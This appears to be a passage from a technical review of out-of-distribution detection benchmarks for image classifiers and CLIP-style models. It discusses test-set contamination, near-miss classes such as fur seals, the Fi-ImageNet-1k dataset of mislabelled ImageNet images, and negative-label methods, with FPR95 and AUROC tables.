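If 59.5% of the images in Places show an ID object and TINS accepts only 12.7% of all Places images, then TINS accepts at most 21% (12.7/59.5) of those showing an ID object. At the same threshold, it accepts 95% of ImageNet images. A detector that accepted ID objects in Places at the same rate as in ImageNet would have an FPR95 of about 57%, and the benchmark would rank it far below TINS.

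The shares are estimates from samples, but an error of a few points wouldn't change the conclusion. A better defence of TINS is that many of the ID objects are minor parts of a scene, and a user may not want a whole landscape labelled "hay". Still, to get an FPR95 this low on Places, the detector must reject most of the pictures that contain an ID object. Learning from the test images probably makes this easier. Once the method has learned labels from a few cornfields, it can reject the rest, whether or not "corn" is an ID class.

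NINCO is a fairer test because its makers removed such images. The NegLabel, CSP and NegRefine results below come from Ansari and colleagues, and the other two come from the papers that introduced those methods.

| Method | FPR95 on NINCO | AUROC on NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 68.7% | 77.3% |
| CSP | 68.7% | 77.9% |
| NegRefine | 62.0% | 81.9% |
| InterNeg | 60.9% | 84.2% |
| TINS | 54.1% | 83.9% |

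The newer methods still do better on NINCO, so contamination doesn't account for all of their gains. But from NegLabel to TINS, FPR95 falls by only 21% on NINCO, compared with 74% on the four older sets. NINCO's classes are also harder, which must explain some of the difference. TINS has no advantage over InterNeg in AUROC on NINCO, and NegRefine comes within about a point of InterNeg's FPR95 without using any ID images or learning from the test data.

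None of these methods comes close to the 27.5% that the Mahalanobis score reached on NINCO with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The comparison isn't quite fair, because that model had trained on ImageNet-1K's labels and CLIP had not. It still suggests that the single-digit results on the older sets make negative labels look more effective than they are.

InterNeg had an FPR95 of 70.0% on the Hard split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, and TINS had 61.7%. About 42% of the images inspected from that split showed an ID object, so even a detector that made no mistakes about new classes could have an FPR95 of around 40%.

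### When the model already knows the concept

It seems odd to call violas out-of-distribution (OOD) for CLIP if CLIP can recognise them. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining OOD by what each model recognises instead of by a list of labels. Under this definition, a picture and its concept are OOD for a model if the similarity between them is at or below that model's threshold.

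They set the threshold with 2,000 ordinary images from four standard datasets. For each image, they found the highest similarity to any of the 553 concept names in the test, then set the threshold at about the 95th percentile of those values. A model therefore recognises a concept if the picture matches the concept's name better than about 95% of the ordinary images match any name on the list.

OODConceptBench has 30,752 pictures, some from web searches and some from image generators, including a harder subset of 14,285. Its concepts include recent, fictional and culturally specific things, as well as fine-grained textures. Some concepts are evidently still unfamiliar to models pretrained on huge collections. Among 37 image-text models, the best recognised 79.8% of the full set and 59.6% of the hard subset. Fine-grained and texture concepts were the most difficult, with an average of 24.6%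 on the hard subset.

Average recognition on the hard subset rose from 22.8% for models released in 2021 to 52.4% for those released in 2025, with a dip in 2023. This comparison by year is less informative because the 2025 group consists of four versions of one model, SigLIP 2, and the 2024 group consists of three versions of another.

The hard subset may also contain a high proportion of bad labels. Luo and colleagues left ordinary web-search errors in the initial collection for later filters to handle. The filter that creates the hard subset keeps the pictures that one CLIP model scores as the worst matches for their assigned names, so a picture with the wrong name is likely to pass it, much as a correctly recognised object could pass the filter that selected ImageNet-O. Web pictures make up 47.5% of the full set and 62.3% of the hard subset, which fits this concern but doesn't prove it.

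Defining OOD by recognition doesn't settle the near-miss cases either. Under this definition, a model recognises a viola if the picture matches "viola" well enough, even if it matches "violin" better. A model may also recognise the bush elephant, but someone with a fixed list of labels still has to decide whether to accept "African elephant" as an answer.

Luo and colleagues also ran an ordinary OOD test on their pictures, and the result depended heavily on the ID set. With pet photographs as ID, AUROC was 83.0% on the full benchmark and 83.1% on the hard subset, so the test didn't reflect the difference in recognition. With CIFAR-100 as ID, AUROC on the full benchmark was 39.5%, so the OOD pictures usually scored as more familiar than the ID ones.

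## Testing on verified near-misses

Test designers can keep classes that closely resemble ID classes, rather than exclude them, and verify that each image belongs to no ID class. This takes more work per image but keeps the hardest cases in the test.

### Fur seals and sea lions

NINCO partly tests on verified near-misses, because its makers dropped doubtful images but deliberately kept difficult classes. *In or Out?* gives a separate FPR95 for each of the 64 classes. Its best detector, the Mahalanobis score on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, accepted none of the California pitcher plants but 98% of the Galápagos fur seals. The table shows the classes the paper singles out as failures, with results for the same score on ConvNeXt, a pretrained convolutional network, for comparison.

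| NINCO class | Usual ID answer | FPR95, vision transformer | FPR95, ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | sea lion | 98% | 100% |
| Cat-faced spider | barn spider | 91% | 87% |
| Donut | bagel | 84% | 77% |
| Chicken quesadilla | burrito | 73% | 83% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | carbonara | 69% | 75% |

Unlike the donut, the fur seal is hard for people too. It has external ears, as sea lions do, so ears don't distinguish it from a sea lion as they do the elephant seal. Changing the detector didn't help much. Of the eleven detectors the researchers tried with the vision transformer, ten accepted at least 95% of the fur seals, and ViM accepted 76%.

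The researchers then gave the same photographs to a vision transformer that still had ImageNet-21K's labels, which include "fur seal". It classified 92% of them as "fur seal" and 6% as "sea lion". A network of this type can therefore tell the two animals apart in these photographs.

The detector's own network had learned the same labels in pretraining. Its final training on ImageNet-1K may have blurred the distinction, or the features may have kept it and the detector failed to use it. Suppose a feature vector has 768 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and fur seals differ from sea lions by an average of 3 in just one of them. A classifier with both labels can set a cutoff halfway between the two averages and get 93% of the fur seals right. A detector that measures total distance from the average sea lion, and accepts 95% of sea lions, will accept about 92% of the fur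 seals, because the ordinary variation in the other 767 numbers hides the difference.

The numbers in that example are invented, but they show that FPR95 can be very high even when the features separate the classes well. The comparison does favour the ImageNet-21K classifier, which had trained on labelled fur seals and only had to pick their name from a list, whereas a detector has to reject fur seals without being given them as a class.

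### Near-misses inside ImageNet-1K

Rozumnyi and colleagues found their near-misses in the ImageNet-1K validation set. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes how ImageNet's labellers only had to say whether a given class was present in each image. They were not offered alternatives, so a labeller asked about "weasel" might well accept a picture of a tayra, a South American relative of the weasel. *Bugs in the Data* had already found that 12.3% of the wildlife images in the validation set had incorrect labels, and that some of them had no correct ImageNet label.

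The candidate images for Fi-ImageNet-1k (September 2026) came from the ReImageNet relabelling project. Its annotators could mark an object "Not sure" or an image "None of ImageNet classes", and were told to prefer "Not sure" if they had any doubt. They marked 2,123 images as uncertain and 474 as outside the label set, but didn't record what those 2,597 images showed. Rozumnyi's team set out to identify their contents.

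The new annotators had five kinds of evidence for each image. For example, one photograph shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, under the original label "electric ray". The annotators saw that label and a description from the language model GPT-5.4, which had to choose one of the 1,000 class names or else state that none applied and name the subject as specifically as it could. They also had a reverse image search, which might find the photograph's source or a close match, and the ID classes that an image-text model ranked closest to the picture. Finally, they saw the classes to which ReImageNet's annotators had often moved other "electric ray" images. The image-text model's ranking helps to catch look-alikes from any part of the label set, and the list of earlier label changes helps to catch classes that people often confuse.

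Two annotators first judged every image independently as OOD, ID or ambiguous. They could judge an image OOD only if they could give the object a specific name and saw no ID object anywhere in the picture. If the two agreed, their verdict was final. If not, a third annotator joined them, and the image counted as ambiguous unless all three reached agreement.

| Verdict | Marked "no ImageNet-1k class" | Marked "uncertain" | All candidates |
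|---|---|---|---|
| OOD, with a specific name | 205 (43.2%) | 450 (21.2%) | 655 (25.2%) |
| Shows an ID object | 197 (41.6%) | 765 (36.0%) | 962 (37.0%) |
| Ambiguous | 72 (15.2%) | 908 (42.8%) | 980 (37.7%) |

The 655 admitted images cover 522 concepts, and 58% of the images originally had an animal label. The annotators marked 358 of them as close siblings of the original label. Besides the tayra, these include a black-footed cat labelled "lynx", a concert tuba labelled "French horn" and a diesel locomotive labelled "electric locomotive". The other 297, which the paper calls ordinary, are less closely related to their labels, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool" and a hexagonal pattern labelled "honeycomb".

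### An uncertain boundary

The 962 images that went back to the ID side show how unreliable a quick "none of these" judgment can be. Trained annotators had placed 474 images outside the label set without recording any doubt, yet the second team found an ID object in more than two-fifths of them. Using all 474 as OOD images would have repeated the contamination of the older test sets.

Volkov and colleagues earlier reported that 3.8% of the validation images show no ID class. The recheck gives a lower share, between 1.3% (counting only the verified images) and 3.3% (also counting the ambiguous ones), if the 2,597 candidates include all such images.

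Some of the ambiguous images are corrupted, rather than cases of a vague class boundary, and are too degraded to judge or show no clear object. Others show an object that the annotators could see but couldn't assign to a single label. Research on training with bad labels had met a similar difficulty. *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (2018) mixed images from 800 ImageNet classes into the other 200 to imitate pictures that belong to no known class. It notes that some of the added images were so similar to the 200 classes that they partly belonged to them, and that the boundary is often hard to draw in real data too.

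Even the meaning of a specific name can be disputed. In many diesel locomotives, the engine generates electricity for motors that turn the wheels, so someone reading very literally could call one an "electric locomotive". Ordinary usage reserves that term for locomotives without such an engine, so the annotators' decision seems right, but it still depends on a judgement about what the ID label means.

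Fi-ImageNet-1k keeps part of the exclusion policy by leaving out the 980 ambiguous images. The researchers also removed those images from the in-distribution side of the test, which consists of the remaining 48,365 validation images, including the 962 they had returned.

### What supervised classifiers accept

Rozumnyi's team tested eight supervised classifiers with 21 detectors each. Every combination accepted most of the near-misses. The table shows the FPR95 of the MSP baseline and of the best detector for four of the classifiers.

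| Classifier | MSP | Best detector | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 85.8% | 80.2% | 74.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.3% | 69.0% | 81.4% |
| EVA-02 | 70.5% | 65.0% | 84.2% |
| DINOv3-7B | 80.2% | 64.4% | 81.0% |

The lowest FPR95, 64.4%, means that DINOv3-7B accepted about 422 of the 655 images. Its detector scales all feature vectors to the same length, then compares an image's distance from the nearest class average with its distance from the average of all the training images. The researchers chose this detector from 21 by its result on the same test images, so even this figure is slightly too low.

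The AUROC figures look better. With EVA-02, a random ID image scores higher than a random near-miss more than 80% of the time. FPR95 is still high because most near-misses score higher than the lowest-scoring 5% of ID images. A user willing to reject more ID images would catch more near-misses.

The supplement extends the test to 30 classifiers, none of which has an FPR95 below 64.4%. Pretraining on the broader ImageNet-21K lowered the best FPR95 by only 4.7 points on average across seven pairs of otherwise matched models. The ViT-B/16 with the Mahalanobis score accepted 69.2% of the images in this test, compared with 27.5% of NINCO's images on average over its classes.

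### Supplying the missing names

Image-text models did worse than the supervised classifiers when given only the ID names. The best of the eight were two versions of SigLIP, which accepted 71.8% of the near-misses. The researchers then added negative labels and used the NegLabel score, which is the ID names' share of the total similarity. They compared several sources of negative labels, including EOE, which uses a language model to generate 500 categories outside the ID set and changes the score slightly. The table shows FPR95.

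| Negative labels | Number of names | CLIP-B/16 | SigLIP 2 | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 87.0% | 71.8% | 77.8% |
| WordNet words far from the ID names | 5,000 | 80.2% | 68.9% | 74.6% |
| EOE | 500 | 79.7% | 64.6% | 70.2% |
| Siblings of each ID class | about 19,600 | 73.4% | 51.3% | 58.6% |
| Siblings and WordNet words | about 24,600 | 71.7% | 51.2% | 58.8% |
| True names of the OOD images | 522 | 33.6% | 6.0% | 13.8% |

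For the sibling list, GPT-5.4 wrote 20 names for each ID class, following a prompt to name things outside the class that people could easily confuse with it in a photograph. One example in the prompt was "Dutch shepherd" for "German shepherd". By contrast, NegLabel normally selects words dissimilar to the ID labels, so its list is unlikely to include "tayra". The sibling names alone lowered SigLIP 2's FPR95 to 51.3%, and adding the WordNet words lowered it only to 51.2%.

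The sibling names do worse than the WordNet words on easier images. On the wild plants from iNaturalist, the average FPR95 was 1.2% with the WordNet words and 40.4% with the siblings, because ImageNet-1K has few plant classes and their siblings don't cover the plants in the test. Using both lists gave 5.2%. Over 13 other test sets, the combined list averaged 46.8%, slightly better than the WordNet words (47.2%) and much better than the siblings (58.3%). A user who expects both tayras and wild plants would therefore do better with both lists.

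Adding more sibling names eventually stops helping. On NINCO, FPR95 fell from 49.9% with five names per class to 40.6% with 60, but on Fi-ImageNet-1k it levelled off at about 59% with 20 to 40 names per class, then rose to 60.9% with every name from ten rounds of generation. The extra names probably started to match ID images, which lowers the threshold. The researchers removed any name that matched an ID class or one of its WordNet synonyms, but that filter would miss a sub-type with a new name, such as "African daisy".

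### Why 6.0% is a bound

With the true names of the OOD images as negative labels, SigLIP 2 accepted only 6.0% of the images (about 39 of 655) as in-distribution. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that its features are good enough to solve the benchmark and that the missing names limit its performance. This agrees with the fur seal test, in which a network could name the animals once it had a label for them.

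Nobody could use this detector in practice, because its list of names comes from the test's own labels, as when Fort and colleagues gave CLIP the OOD names. A realistic list would also have to cover things absent from the test, and each extra name could match an ID image. The researchers therefore treat 6.0% as a lower bound on FPR95 for this model and scoring method. This bound is empirical, not mathematical, since another set of phrases might separate the images better.

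The image selection may also make the bound look better than it would on near-misses in general. Annotators admitted an image only if they could name its subject specifically, and they could see GPT-5.4's suggested name. Objects that models and people find hard to name probably ended up among the 980 ambiguous images. The sibling list could have a smaller advantage of the same kind, because GPT-5.4 also wrote that list and may have used the names it suggested to the annotators. No one has published a measurement of either effect. One way to check the second would be to have a different language model write the siblings.

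### Close siblings and ordinary images

If near-miss classes were the main source of difficulty, detectors should reject ordinary images far more easily than images from those classes. The supplement reports results for the two groups separately for image-text models, using the ID names alone and three versions of the EOE prompt. The table gives the average FPR95 of the eight models.

| Names supplied | All 655 images | 358 close siblings | 297 ordinary images |
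|---|---|---|---|
| ID names only | 79.7% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Plus 500 look-alikes unrelated to the ID set's broad categories | 78.4% | 85.2% | 70.1% |
| Plus 500 look-alikes from different domains | 83.4% | 94.9% | 69.4% |
| Plus 500 specific objects missing from the ID set | 70.2% | 71.4% | 68.8% |

With the ID names alone, the siblings were only 7.5 points harder than the ordinary images. For a single model, the margin from sampling error alone would be about six points on a difference of this size. The same models and score averaged an FPR95 of 60.9% on NINCO, so even the ordinary images are much harder than NINCO's. Being a close sibling of the original label therefore explains only a small part of the difficulty for these models. However, the ordinary group may include siblings of other ID classes, because the annotators compared each object only with its original label.

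The third row shows that the wrong negative labels can make a detector worse. When the prompt asked for categories that look similar to the ID classes but come from different domains, FPR95 on the siblings rose to 94.9%. A likely explanation is that the new names matched some ID images, which lowered the threshold, but didn't match the siblings, so more siblings passed as ID.

The results for the supervised classifiers are not split this way, so the 64.4% covers images that people had mislabelled, about half of which show close siblings, rather than near-miss classes alone.

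### Learning from mislabelled training images

Every image in Fi-ImageNet-1k was once accepted as an example of an ID class. The training images were found and checked in much the same way, so some of them probably show tayras labelled "weasel". A network that accepts a tayra as a weasel may therefore have learned its training labels accurately. If the training images define what a class covers, which was one possible position in the dispute about the Sumatran orangutan, then the tayra would be an ID animal.

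This is an inference, because neither Rozumnyi's team nor Volkov and colleagues examined the training set. If the verified rate of 655 images in 50,000 also held for the 1.3 million training images, about 17,000 of them would show no ID class, or about 17 per class. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that the training and validation sets differ in their distribution of images, so the real number could be quite different.

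*Confident Learning* (2019) searched the training set automatically for label problems and found both wrong labels and images with several valid labels. But the method looks for images that seem to belong under another of the 1,000 labels, so it is poorly suited to finding images that belong under none of them.

The results for image-text models suggest that ImageNet's training labels aren't the whole explanation. These models weren't trained on ImageNet's labels, yet they accepted at least 71.8% of the images when given only the ID names. Their training captions may contain similar mistakes, but a tayra also looks like a weasel. NINCO's fur seals support the same conclusion, since detectors accepted them even though the photographs came from wildlife observers with the correct species name.

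There is weak evidence that the training labels contribute to these errors. With the best detector for each model and test set, the supervised classifiers' average FPR95 rises from 27.9% on NINCO to 69.7% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, while that of image-text models using the ID names alone rises from 60.9% to 79.7%. The supervised models therefore lose most of their lead on the images that ImageNet's process had mislabelled, which would make sense if they had learned the same mistakes. However, the two groups use different detectors, and the image-text models had less room to get worse.

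The 655 images cover 522 concepts, most of which appear only once, and this variety is a reason to expect a small effect. ReImageNet's annotators had also rewritten some class definitions to fit the pictures. The "tiger cat" class, for instance, contains tabby cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. Mistakes common enough to change what a class contains may therefore have been counted as in-distribution, leaving mostly rare mistakes in Fi-ImageNet-1k.

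To test this directly, researchers could search the training images labelled "weasel" for tayras, and run similar searches for a sample of the other concepts. If detectors more often accept concepts that appear in the training images than equally similar concepts that don't, the training labels are probably part of the cause. Researchers could then remove the images they found, retrain the classifier and measure FPR95 again. *Confident Learning* describes a similar experiment, which removed growing shares of the suspect images and retrained networks from scratch, but its focus was ordinary accuracy.

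### Small size and selected images

A set of 655 images is small compared with the tens of thousands in some older tests, but it is large enough to support the main result. For an FPR95 near 65%, the margin of error is just under four points. Rozumnyi's team also drew 1,000 random samples of 655 images from each of 14 other test sets. The samples' average FPR95 stayed within 0.13 points of the full set's value, so a small sample doesn't make a test look harder on average.

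The dataset's size limits finer comparisons. The two best detectors for a given classifier differ by less than three points, too little to establish which is better. The dataset also has only about 1.25 images per concept, too few to show how a detector treats tayras in general. NINCO has 91 photographs of fur seals, which are enough for a usable estimate for that species.

How the images were selected affects the meaning of the result more than how many there are. ImageNet's labellers had mistaken them for ID classes, so the set contains the unfamiliar images that people found most confusing and omits the many they correctly rejected. A system's 64.4% acceptance rate on this set therefore won't match its rate on the unfamiliar images it receives in use. But the two rates could be close if those images have already passed a hurried human check, as with photographs that volunteers have filed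 under the wrong species.

Selecting images by human error has the advantage of not building in the weaknesses of any one classifier, unlike the method behind ImageNet-O, which kept images that had fooled one particular network. The OOD images also come from the same source as the ID images, although the researchers acknowledge that some differences in appearance may remain.
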